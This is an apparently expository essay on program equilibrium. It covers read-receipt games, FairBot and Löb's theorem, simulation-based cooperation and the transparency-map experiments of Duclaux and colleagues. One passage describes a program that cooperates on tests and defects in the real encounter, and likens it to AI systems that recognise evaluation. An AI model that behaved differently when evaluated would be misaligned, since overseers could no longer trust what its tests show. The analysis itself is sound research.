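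Suppose that α is greater than 1 − z = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 0.474. Program 2 defects at count 0 because defection is its fallback. At count 1, program 1 assigns a probability of at least 0.526 to program 2 being at count 0, and so at most 0.474 to program 2 cooperating. That is less than α, so program 1 defects. Program 2 at count 1 then assigns a probability of 0.526 to program 1 also being at count 1 and defecting, so program 2 defects too. The same argument applies to program 1 at count 2, program 2 at count 2, and every count after that, so neither program cooperates, however many receipts arrive.

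This proof does not depend on the probability that the codes are sealed. Even if the codes are always open and everyone knows it, the programs still defect at every count. The induction starts from the fallback action of a program that has read nothing, whereas in the electronic mail game it starts because player 2, having received no message, thinks that the state is probably a.

If α is at most 0.474, two patterns of behaviour are self-consistent, meaning that each program's action fits its estimate of what the other will do:

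- Both programs cooperate at every count from 1 up. The program with the most doubt is program 1 at count 1, which gives a probability of 0.474 to program 2 cooperating. Every other program with a positive count is certain that the other cooperates. When the codes are open, both cooperate 90% of the time, and program 1 cooperates alone the other 10%.
- Both programs always defect. Each then gives a probability of 0 to the other cooperating.

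Only these two patterns are self-consistent. The value of α doesn't determine which one occurs, so the code must also specify how a program forms its estimate. Two programs will cooperate if they start by assuming cooperation from count 1 and revise that assumption only where it fails. If they start by assuming defection, nothing will lead them to revise that assumption.

### How the payoffs set the threshold

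No value of α follows from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better even against a certain cooperator. To get one, we can assume that the other program would meet defection with defection. Compared with mutual defection, cooperating together then gains R − P, and cooperating alone loses P − S. The threshold L/(M + L) from the film game becomes

α = (P − S)/(R − S).

With ε = 0.1, cooperation can survive if α is below 0.474. The usual payoffs (R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1) give an α of 1/3, so cooperation can survive. If S is −3 instead, α is 3/5 and cooperation collapses. With R and P unchanged, α reaches 0.474 when S is −1.8.

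More reliable receipts don't make cooperation possible when S is −3, because (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) is always below one half. If S is −1, the programs can cooperate even when half of all receipts are lost.

The assumption behind this formula is only partly realistic. A program that has read the other's code can respond to the rule it finds there, including a rule that defects at low counts. But it can't respond to a particular defection, because it doesn't know the other's count. The formula therefore applies better to a designer choosing a rule for the other side to read than to a program that already has its count.

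Doubt about *when* a file arrives can also destroy cooperation, even if every file is sure to arrive. Morris and Shin describe a version of the generals' problem in which payoffs build up second by second. In the equivalent problem for programs, program 1 sends its code, which arrives either immediately or one second later, with equal probability. The programs have no shared clock, and each must decide how long to wait before it starts cooperating.

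Suppose program 2 starts y seconds after receiving the code. Between y and y + 1 seconds after sending the code, program 1 thinks it only 50% likely that program 2 has started. If α is above one half, program 1 therefore waits until y + 1 seconds after sending. Program 2 is equally unsure about program 1, so it waits as many seconds after receiving the code as program 1 waits after sending it. Program 1's wait would have to be both one second longer than program 2's and equal to it, which is impossible for finite waiting times, so neither program ever starts.

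### If a program that has read nothing cooperates

The induction spreads whatever the programs do at the bottom of the chain. Suppose that the fallback action is to cooperate. Program 1 at count 1 then gives a probability of at least 0.526 to program 2 cooperating. If α is no higher than that, program 1 cooperates, which gives program 2 a reason to cooperate at count 1, and so on through every count. With ε = 0.1, the possible patterns when the codes are open are:

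| Threshold α | Fallback: defect | Fallback: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.474 | Cooperate from count 1, or always defect | Always cooperate |
| Between 0.474 and 0.526 | Always defect | Always cooperate |
| Above 0.526 | Always defect | Always cooperate, or defect from count 1 |

In the middle row, the fallback alone determines whether two programs that have exchanged a thousand receipts cooperate. As ε shrinks, the range of values this row covers narrows towards one half.

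A program with a cooperative fallback can be exploited when the codes are sealed. Suppose the codes are sealed 60% of the time, with S = −1 and α = 1/3. If both programs have the cooperative fallback, each earns 2. Suppose player 1's designer then changes one line so that program 1 defects when its count is 0, which happens only when the codes are sealed. When the codes are open, program 2 reads the altered code, finds that program 1 still cooperates at every count it could have, and so cooperates. Program 1 now earns 3 when the codes are sealed and 2 when they are open, for an average of 2.6. Program 2's average falls to 0.2.

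A match program would defect whenever it read the other program's code, because it would notice the changed line. As we saw, match programs with a cooperative fallback are in equilibrium if each fails to read the other at most two-thirds of the time. Here program 1 fails 60% of the time and program 2 fails 64% of the time, so the equilibrium still holds. If the codes were sealed 70% of the time, it would not.

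### Why match programs do not unravel

Two match programs can cooperate in the read-receipt game with a defecting fallback and the harsher payoff of S = −3, where cautious programs always defect for every positive ε. When the codes are open, program 1 always reads program 2's code and cooperates, and program 2 cooperates 90% of the time. Program 1 earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 on average, and program 2 earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. A designer who submits any other text earns at most 0. The match programs are in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 0.4.

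Both kinds of program can read the other's rule, but not the private signal to which the other will apply it. At count 17, a cautious program can't determine whether the other's count is 16 or 17, and the other's choice may depend on that. A match program that has read a copy of itself cooperates whatever its count, so the difference between 16 and 17 doesn't matter.

A cautious program and a match program also assess the risk at different times. At count 1, program 1 assigns only a 47% probability to program 2 having read its code, so cooperating has an expected payoff of about −0.63, and a cautious program doesn't cooperate. The designer of a match program accepted that risk in advance because the average payoff over all counts is 1.5. Readable code can supply the binding plan that Morris and Shin's generals lacked, and it lets each side check that the other has adopted it.

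One program with a fixed rule is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose S stays at −3 and α at 0.6 for program 1, but program 2 cooperates whenever it has received program 1's code and found the cautious rule there. Program 1 still defects at count 1, but at count 2 it knows that its code arrived and that program 2 will therefore cooperate, so it cooperates too. When the codes are open, both programs now cooperate 81% of the time, and program 2 cooperates alone 9% of the time.

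### When the other side may see the wrong thing

In the read-receipt game, a file either arrives intact or doesn't arrive. Economists have mostly studied a different fault, in which what the observer sees may be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise of this kind removes the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a simple game. A leader chooses left or right, and a follower sees a signal of that choice before choosing left or right too. The leader's payoff comes first:

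| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. Whatever the follower chooses, the leader does better with right, just as defecting is always better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader gets 4.80 from left and 3.20 from right, so the leader plays left.

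Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the follower is certain that the leader plays left. If the signal shows right, the follower attributes this to error and plays left anyway. The leader could then switch to right and earn 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays left for certain. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play right.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays left 99% of the time. A signal that shows right is then equally likely to come from an error or from the leader really playing right, which makes the follower indifferent. The follower plays left after about 49% of these signals, just often enough to make the leader indifferent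 as well. As the noise shrinks, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this to more players. For almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game survives approximately.

Huck and Müller's subjects behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders played left in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. So the subjects needed some practice when the noise was easy to notice, but the leader's advantage did not vanish.

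Bagwell's argument threatens cooperation between programs that form beliefs about the other program's code from what they read. If a cautious program assigns probability 1 to everyone submitting cooperative code, it will treat a file containing "always defect" as a misreading and cooperate. A designer can then submit defecting code without losing the other program's cooperation. The match program avoids this problem because it uses no such beliefs and defects whenever the text it reads differs from its own, however unlikely the difference.

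It also matters whether a faulty signal is wrong or missing. Suppose that in Huck and Müller's game the follower sees the leader's true choice 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, and plays left on seeing nothing. A leader who switched from left to right would earn 0.9 × 3.20 + 0.1 × 6.40 = 3.52, less than the 4.80 from playing left. The leader can therefore commit without randomising, as long as the signal is missing no more than half the time. For the same reason, Bagwell's problem doesn't arise in the read-receipt game. The chain of doubts about what the other program has received destroys cooperation there.

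The cost of reading can also be a problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to see the leader's action, payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. Likewise, a designer who expects the other program to cooperate has no reason to pay to read its code, and if nobody reads, everybody can defect. Match programs avoid this problem too. A program that saves the cost of reading by always cooperating has a different text, so a match program that pays to read it will defect.

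### Sealed code and hidden contracts

When code is sealed, a designer is like someone who hires an agent under a secret contract. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that if the contracts are common knowledge, players can use agents to make any outcome the unique equilibrium, provided that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Michael Katz (1991) showed that if the contracts are unobservable, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as without agents, so both players defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

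Some other games are exceptions. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), the other side can see that a player has hired an agent, but not the terms of the contract. In one example, a proposer offers either 1 or 5 out of 6, and the responder can accept or reject. A responder who plays in person accepts 1, so the proposer offers 1. But if the responder pays for an agent, the proposer may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who accepts 1, and so offer 5. Hiring an agent can therefore hint at the contract's terms even when they are secret.

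Sealed programs can't use this hint to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Koçkesen and Ok's result requires the original game to have another equilibrium that the delegating player would prefer, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found in *Unobserved Delegation* that the benefit of hidden delegation can also depend on whether the agent gets instructions or incentives, on repetition, and on how likely the other side is to observe the contract.

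A designer often won't know in advance whether the code will be sealed. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) models a defender with a similar problem, who commits to a randomised strategy without knowing whether the attacker can observe it. In many games where the attacker has a single resource, the best strategy to commit to openly is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it, so the defender can use it in either case. Similarly, a designer can submit a match program with a defecting fallback without knowing whether the codes will be sealed. If they are, the program defects, which is what the designer would have chosen anyway.

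### Making the reading public

Cooperation between cautious programs with a threshold of 0.6 collapses because each one's evidence about what the other has read is private. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2023) found that private evidence is also a handicap in repeated bargaining. A responder who sees a noisy signal of each offer can secure a positive payoff if the proposer sees it too, but not otherwise.

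Several remedies can make it public, or nearly public, that a reading succeeded. The table shows how high α can be before cooperation becomes impossible, when ε = 0.1 and the fallback is defection. Each remedy works only if something else is already common knowledge.

| What the programs rely on | Highest α that allows cooperation | What must already be common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts without limit | 0.474 | How the receipts work |
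| Announcement that codes are open, then receipts | 0.474 | That both hear the announcement |
| Receipts with a cap | 0.9 | The cap |
| Announcement that both files have arrived | 1 | That both hear it and that it is true |
| One interpreter for both programs | 1 | That both run on it and that it holds the true code |

In every row, always defecting is self-consistent too. Making the reading public permits cooperation without guaranteeing it.

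An announcement helps only if the announcer makes it after learning that both programs have read the code. An announcement that the codes are open leaves the doubt about whether the files arrived. If the announcer sends each program a private notice that both files have arrived, and each notice independently has a 10% chance of getting lost, a program that receives its notice assigns probability 0.9 to the other having received one too. Two programs that act on these notices alone can cooperate for α up to 0.9.

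A single interpreter goes further, because it can give both programs their inputs or give neither anything. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, describe a related device that obtains both agents' code, simulates their interaction and shows them both the result. They suggest that a trusted third party could run it. Cryptography might also let the agents run it together, with nobody learning anything if either departs from its share of the computation.

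But a shared view of each other's behaviour is not enough for agents to cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues show that if the device runs a single simulation of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Once the real agents have watched the simulation, neither one's choice can affect the other's. The match program avoids this problem because it responds to the code that will determine the other's action.

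A cap on receipts helps for the same reason as in the electronic mail game, but the cap must be common knowledge. If program 2 believes that program 1 is still waiting for receipts, it expects program 1 to defect, so it defects too.

Programs can sometimes cooperate without knowing that there is a cap. Suppose it is common knowledge that receipts for program 1's code are switched off 10% of the time, but neither program knows whether they are off this time. If program 1 sends its code and hears nothing, it now assigns a 63% probability to the code having arrived, because the receipts may be off. That is enough for cooperation at α = 0.6.

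If sending receipts is voluntary, the programs may settle on a cap themselves, as the players do in one equilibrium of Binmore and Samuelson's *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001). But Morris found that coordination may still fail when players choose whether to communicate.

The remaining option is to write programs that cooperate once they have read suitable code, regardless of how many receipts follow. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, gets a similar effect with players who don't carry out every step of the induction. These players have an equilibrium with the best available payoffs, which change only gradually as messages become less reliable. For programs, such a rule requires each side to know that the other program's designer can't intervene after the receipts are counted.

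## Do proof and simulation get around the infinite regress?

Suppose we want a program that, unlike the match program, predicts the other program's action and cooperates only if the other will cooperate. The obvious way to write it is to run the other program's code and copy the result. But if both designers submit this program, each copy runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever picks an action.

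FairBot, a program designed by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates with it, rather than running that program. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects if there isn't. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

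When two FairBots meet, they both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. This outcome is less clear from their rule, since mutual defection seems to fit it too. To cooperate, the first would apparently have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and no finite proof could contain all that.

### Löb's theorem

Write □X for "X is provable" and ⊢ X for "the system proves X". We might expect a proof system to be able to prove □X → X for any statement X, since this only says that if X has a proof, X is true. Löb's theorem says that a system can do this only for statements it can prove anyway:

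if ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.

For example, let X be "0 = 1". Then □X → X means that the system never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that it is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Levine points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates and B the statement that program 2 cooperates. If both programs are FairBots, then

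A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Mutual cooperation follows in three steps:

1. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable. So □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
2. By the programs' rules, □A gives B and □B gives A. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. The system can prove step 2 itself, because it only needs the two rules. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

So a proof exists that both programs cooperate. Both find this proof, so they cooperate. The derivation uses only the programs' rules, so the two FairBots can have different source code or even be written in different programming languages.

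The theorem's proof shows what happened to the regress. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate". We can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then C". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system proves □Ψ → C. It also proves □Ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that the system can reproduce. So it proves C, and once C is provable, both programs cooperate. We have therefore shown that if Ψ is provable, then C. This is equivalent to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ, and C follows. Because Ψ refers to itself, the proof doesn't have to work through the chain of "proves that the other proves".

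### Proofs of limited length

FairBot might never finish running, because it searches through all possible proofs. Critch and colleagues study a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which tries every text of up to k characters and defects if none is a proof that the other player cooperates. They asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics what two copies would do against each other. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% predicted that the search would fail.

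But two copies of DupocBot cooperate if their limit k is large enough. This follows from the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a statement about k, here that the two copies cooperate. Suppose that f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, and that the system proves, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for all large enough k.

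The logarithm appears because it is roughly the number of digits in k. One general proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k takes little more than writing that number down. The proof DupocBot needs therefore grows much more slowly than the length limit on its search, and it falls within that limit once k is large enough.

The two programs' limits can differ, as long as both are large enough. Trying texts in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate in a fraction of a second. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind by computer, using the proof language Lean.

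The same theorem can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies with a large enough k defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot. The outcome depends on which action the programs try to prove. The action they would take if the search failed doesn't affect the outcome, unlike the fallback in the read-receipt game.

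### Proving and knowing

The definition of common knowledge by public events is also finite. It is a single statement X, defined as "everyone knows both the fact in question and X". Logicians call a statement defined in terms of itself like this a fixed point. X and Ψ are both fixed points, and each replaces an endless list.

The resemblance is limited, as changing "prove" to "know" in FairBot's rule shows. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if it knows that the other does. A program can't know something false, so each cooperates only when the other does. Whenever they cooperate, both know it, so mutual cooperation is a public event. The generals who never attack alone are in the same position. The programs satisfy the rule if they always cooperate and also if they never do, so the rule doesn't determine which they do.

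Barasz and colleagues use a theorem that a self-referential equation has only one solution if the unknown statement appears only inside "is provable". Equations about knowledge can have many solutions. For example, every public event satisfies "X if and only if everyone knows X", and so does 0 = 1. By contrast, if a system proves "X if and only if X is provable", then by Löb's theorem it proves X.

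Löb's theorem can't hold for knowledge. Everyone knows that whatever they know is true, so if the theorem did hold, everyone would know everything, including that 0 = 1. FairBots get their unique outcome from a limitation that proof systems have and knowledge, as we defined it, doesn't.

Proofs also concern a narrower range of facts, namely what two programs would do if each received the other's code. This is the same in every encounter, and a lost message doesn't change it. Under our definition of knowledge, a program that has read both codes already knows this, however hard it is to work out, and the proof search is how it gets worked out. But reasoning about the codes can't establish whether a file arrived in a particular encounter.

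### What the proofs take for granted

Suppose that program 1 always reads program 2's code, but program 2 may fail to read program 1's, in which case it defects. Let v be the statement that program 2's reading succeeded. Each program still insists on a proof that the other will actually cooperate, so

A ↔ □B and B ↔ (v ∧ □A).

Since B implies v, any proof of B would also give a proof of v. If v isn't provable, neither is B, so program 1 defects. Program 2 then can't prove that program 1 cooperates, because that is false, so program 2 defects too.

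The argument doesn't depend on whether v is true, so the programs defect even if program 2 has read the code perfectly, and even if reading fails only once in a million encounters. Nobody can prove from arithmetic alone that a file has arrived, so v is provable only if somebody adds it, or something that implies it, to the axioms.

Asking for a weaker proof doesn't help. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. Suppose program 1 followed this rule and found such a proof. The system could then prove that program 1 cooperates, hence that program 2 does, and hence v. So without v, no such proof exists.

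If we add v as an axiom to the system that both programs use, B is equivalent to □A, and the original derivation works again. An axiom is its own one-line proof, and the system can check that this proof exists, so □v is provable, and so are □□v and every further layer. The shared axiom therefore has the same effect as a public announcement, and we don't need more axioms to establish that program 1 can prove v or that program 2 can prove that program 1 can.

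The standard model assumes this axiom implicitly, by defining the game so that each program runs on the other's true code. The assumption is easier to see when Critch and colleagues apply their result to institutions. They imagine two institutions with DupocBot-like policies signing a document that predicts their cooperation and thereby brings it about. The document includes records of each side's inspection of the other, which must be "adequate to create common knowledge" of their readiness to cooperate. Löb's theorem replaces the chain of predictions about what each side will do, but the inspection still has to be public.

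### When the axioms are false or different

If v is an axiom but is false because program 2 fails to read the code, program 1 still proves that program 2 will cooperate, and so cooperates alone. If program 2's readings fail 10% of the time, this happens 10% of the time. FairBot avoided cooperating alone only because its proof system proved nothing false.

If the programs use different systems, they can cooperate as long as program 1's system contains the axiom v. Program 1 needs v because it has to prove something about a program that may not have read its code. Program 2 only has to prove that program 1 will cooperate, and it can read in program 1's code which axioms program 1 uses. If only program 2's system contains v, both programs defect, just as when neither system does.

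Two agents can cooperate even if their proof systems differ a great deal. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both systems contain a common core in which Löb's theorem holds, and that the core can prove that both contain it. A FairBot that assumes arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent. But the second FairBot can be exploited by a program that cooperates only if arithmetic proves 0 = 1. That program always defects, but the FairBot "proves" that the program cooperates, and so cooperates with it.

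The regress comes back if the programs get their axioms from messages. Suppose program 1 adopts v only when it receives a receipt from program 2. Program 2 can read this rule in program 1's code, but the code doesn't show whether the receipt arrived. To prove that program 1 will cooperate, program 2 needs another axiom saying that the receipt arrived, which it can adopt only after getting a receipt for the receipt. Program 1 then needs an axiom saying that this second receipt arrived, and so on.

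A program that requires this kind of proof behaves like a cautious program with α = 1, so it defects at every count in the read-receipt game. Proof gets around the regress only when the facts it needs are in the code or in axioms both sides can see.

### Proving something weaker

Programs that can't be sure of v have two ways to cooperate. One is to prove only that the other program *would* cooperate if it received the right code. FairBot proves this in the standard model, and the proof doesn't depend on v. If two FairBots are written to defect when they can't read the other's code, each cooperates whenever its own reading succeeds, exactly as two match programs with the same fallback do. A designer can't gain by submitting a program that defects when it reads FairBot's code, because FairBot would find no proof and defect too.

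So FairBot can avoid ever cooperating alone by insisting on a proof about this encounter, but then it needs v. If it does without v, it sometimes cooperates alone.

The other way is to search for a proof about probabilities. Critch and colleagues consider a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. They show that for large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

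We can adapt this to unreliable reading by replacing the axiom v with an axiom that each reading succeeds with probability 0.9. Each program now cooperates if it has read the other's code and can prove that the other had at least a 0.9 chance of cooperating. If it is provable that both have this chance, then each cooperates whenever it reads the other, so each does have this chance. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that both have it. If the programs required a chance of 0.95 instead, there would be no such proof, because neither can cooperate more often than it reads. A high chance that v is true can therefore support cooperation, but the programs must share an axiom about that chance and must not require a higher chance of cooperation from each other.

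Most agents predict each other without proving anything. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld and the host treat the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other. They leave open whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

An Alignment Forum post, *prediction based robust cooperation*, reports that Löb's theorem no longer leads programs to cooperate when probabilistic predictions replace proofs. It considers a substitute called NicerBot, which cooperates with slightly higher probability than it expects from the other program. Two copies that predict each other correctly must both always cooperate, since otherwise each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other. But NicerBot isn't a best reply to itself. If its margin is 0.01, a program that cooperates only 99% of the time still gets full cooperation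 in return, and earns 2.01 instead of 2.

### Simulation with a random stop

Simulation also becomes workable with a small change. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability g. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as input and copies the result.

When two copies meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But each program has a chance g of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain is certain to end. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − g)/g, which is 9 if g is 0.1 and 99 if g is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the move of the one below, so two copies always cooperate, however small g is.

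Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

Suppose the other designer submits a program that cooperates with probability c. The simulating program then cooperates with probability g + (1 − g)c, so the other program earns

3[g + (1 − g)c] − c = 3g + (2 − 3g)c.

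If g is less than 2/3, this is highest when c is 1, where it equals 2. Two simulating programs are therefore in equilibrium for any g up to 2/3, which is also the bound given in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. We found the same bound for match programs that cooperate when they can't read the other's code. In both cases, a program that always defects gains only when the other cooperates without looking.

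The chain of simulations resembles the chain of message counts in the electronic mail game, but it has cooperation at the bottom instead of the safe action. Each program also copies the action of the one below it instead of weighing the risk, so the action at the bottom reaches the top unchanged, even if the loss from cooperating alone is large. If the program instead defected outright with probability g, two copies would always defect.

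### Simulating the failures too

A simulation usually gives the simulated program the true code, so it assumes that reading succeeds, as the standard proofs do. Suppose each program actually fails to read the other with probability ε, and defects when it fails. If the simulations omit these failures, each program cooperates whenever its own reading succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − ε.

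If the simulations include the failures, the chain can end in two ways. A program might cooperate outright, or it might fail to read and defect. Let x be the probability that a program cooperates. It has to read successfully and then either cooperate outright or copy a simulated cooperator, so

x = (1 − ε)[g + (1 − g)x], which gives x = (1 − ε)g / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − g)].

With ε = 0.1, the results are:

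| Chance g of cooperating outright | Chance of cooperating if simulations leave out failures | Chance of cooperating if simulations include failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 82% |

A more realistic simulation can thus nearly wipe out cooperation. When g is 0.01, reading failures are about ten times as common as outright cooperation, so most chains end in defection. Making g smaller was harmless when every reading succeeded, but here it lengthens the chain and makes a failure more likely. A designer who wants the simulations to include failures should make g large compared with ε.

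### Mixing the two methods, and adding players

The programs can cooperate even if one designer uses proof and the other uses simulation. Let program 1 be FairBot and program 2 the simulating program. If it is provable that program 2 cooperates, then program 1 cooperates, so program 2 cooperates, either outright or by copying program 1. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that program 2 cooperates, so both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves this and shows that CIMCIC also cooperates with both. The match program defects against all three.

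FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The simulating program sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if PrudentBot's rule allows for this happening with probability g.

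Proof and simulation suit different opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas a simulating program only needs to run it.

But with three players, the simulations can multiply forever. If each program simulates both of the others, every program in the chain starts an average of 2(1 − g) new simulations, which is more than one when g is below one half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some of its first entries removed, so it starts nearer the end. The programs then stop with probability 1, and they can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest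 payoff the others could force on that player.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared sequence, simulating programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. The shared sequence lets the programs agree on the depth without exchanging messages about it, but only because the model guarantees that they all receive the same numbers.

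## What happens when programs know each other only in part?

In most of the models so far, a program receives either the other program's exact code or nothing. Real agents often have partial knowledge of each other. For example, two AI agents might know only that they belong to the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues represent this with a *transparency map*.

The players choose from a finite set of programs. A map turns player 1's program into a belief, which assigns a probability to every program in the set. Player 2's program receives this belief instead of the code and outputs an action. Player 1's program likewise receives a belief about player 2's program. If each belief always gives probability 1 to the program actually submitted, this is an ordinary program game. If each belief is the same whatever the other player submits, the programs get no information about each other, and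 choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

Suppose player 2's program learns only how player 1's program behaves on some test inputs. Player 1 can then submit a program that cooperates on every test and defects in the real encounter, if it can tell the two apart. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so player 1 gets 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them raise the same concern.

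A player has *undetectable deviations* if this kind of switch is always possible. For any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any action the player might want, some other program takes that action on receiving that belief and looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (those in which nobody chooses a program at random) have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure equilibria.

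To see why, take any pure equilibrium. Player 1 could switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 but plays a best reply to player 2's action. Player 2's program would still play that action. Since player 1 can't gain by switching, player 1's original action must already be a best reply. The same is true of player 2. Conversely, programs that ignore their input can play any pure equilibrium of the original game.

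In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation. By the same argument, this player defects in every pure equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating and at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so both defect.

### Eight programs with blurred identities

A map can also blur the programs without making any two of them look identical. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with eight programs and the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as above.

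| Program | What it does when it knows the other program |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the other would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the other would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the other would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
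| DupocBot | Cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Defects if it can prove that the other defects against it |

Each program also has a cautious version for when it receives only a belief. This version works out what it would do against each program in the set and cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α.

The experiments use two families of maps. In the behavioural maps, the distance between two programs is the number of the eight opponents they treat differently. In the syntactic maps, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. Both families give a program at distance d from the true one a probability proportional to exp(−d/T), where a higher temperature T makes the belief vaguer.

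For example, suppose the other player submits DupocBot and the behavioural map has a temperature of 1. We can calculate from the published outcomes that the belief gives DupocBot a probability of 67%. TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot get 9% each, DefectBot gets 3%, and the other three get 2% in total. DupocBot would cooperate with itself, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have a probability of about 77%. Two cautious DupocBots therefore cooperate if α is 0.75 but not if it is 0.8.

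To compare the two families, Duclaux and colleagues measure how much uncertainty a map removes. When eight programs are equally likely, a player has 3 bits of uncertainty about which one the other player submitted. The transparency level t is the share of this uncertainty that a single program drawn at random from the belief removes on average. It runs from 0 to 1, and the experiments covered that range in steps of 0.01.

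The table shows the lowest level at which some equilibrium has both players always cooperating.

| Caution α | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every level. To find out which equilibrium players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs that meet at random, with a program's share growing whenever it earns more than average. At or above the levels in the table, every population ended in full cooperation. For instance, with α at 0.8 and behavioural maps, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but every population cooperates at t = 0.48.

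Below these levels, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions, all with behavioural maps, were three narrow ranges of t: 0.03 for α = 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 for α = 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 for α = 0.9. Partly cooperative equilibria exist there, but the populations kept cycling among four programs, with both sides cooperating about 20% of the time.

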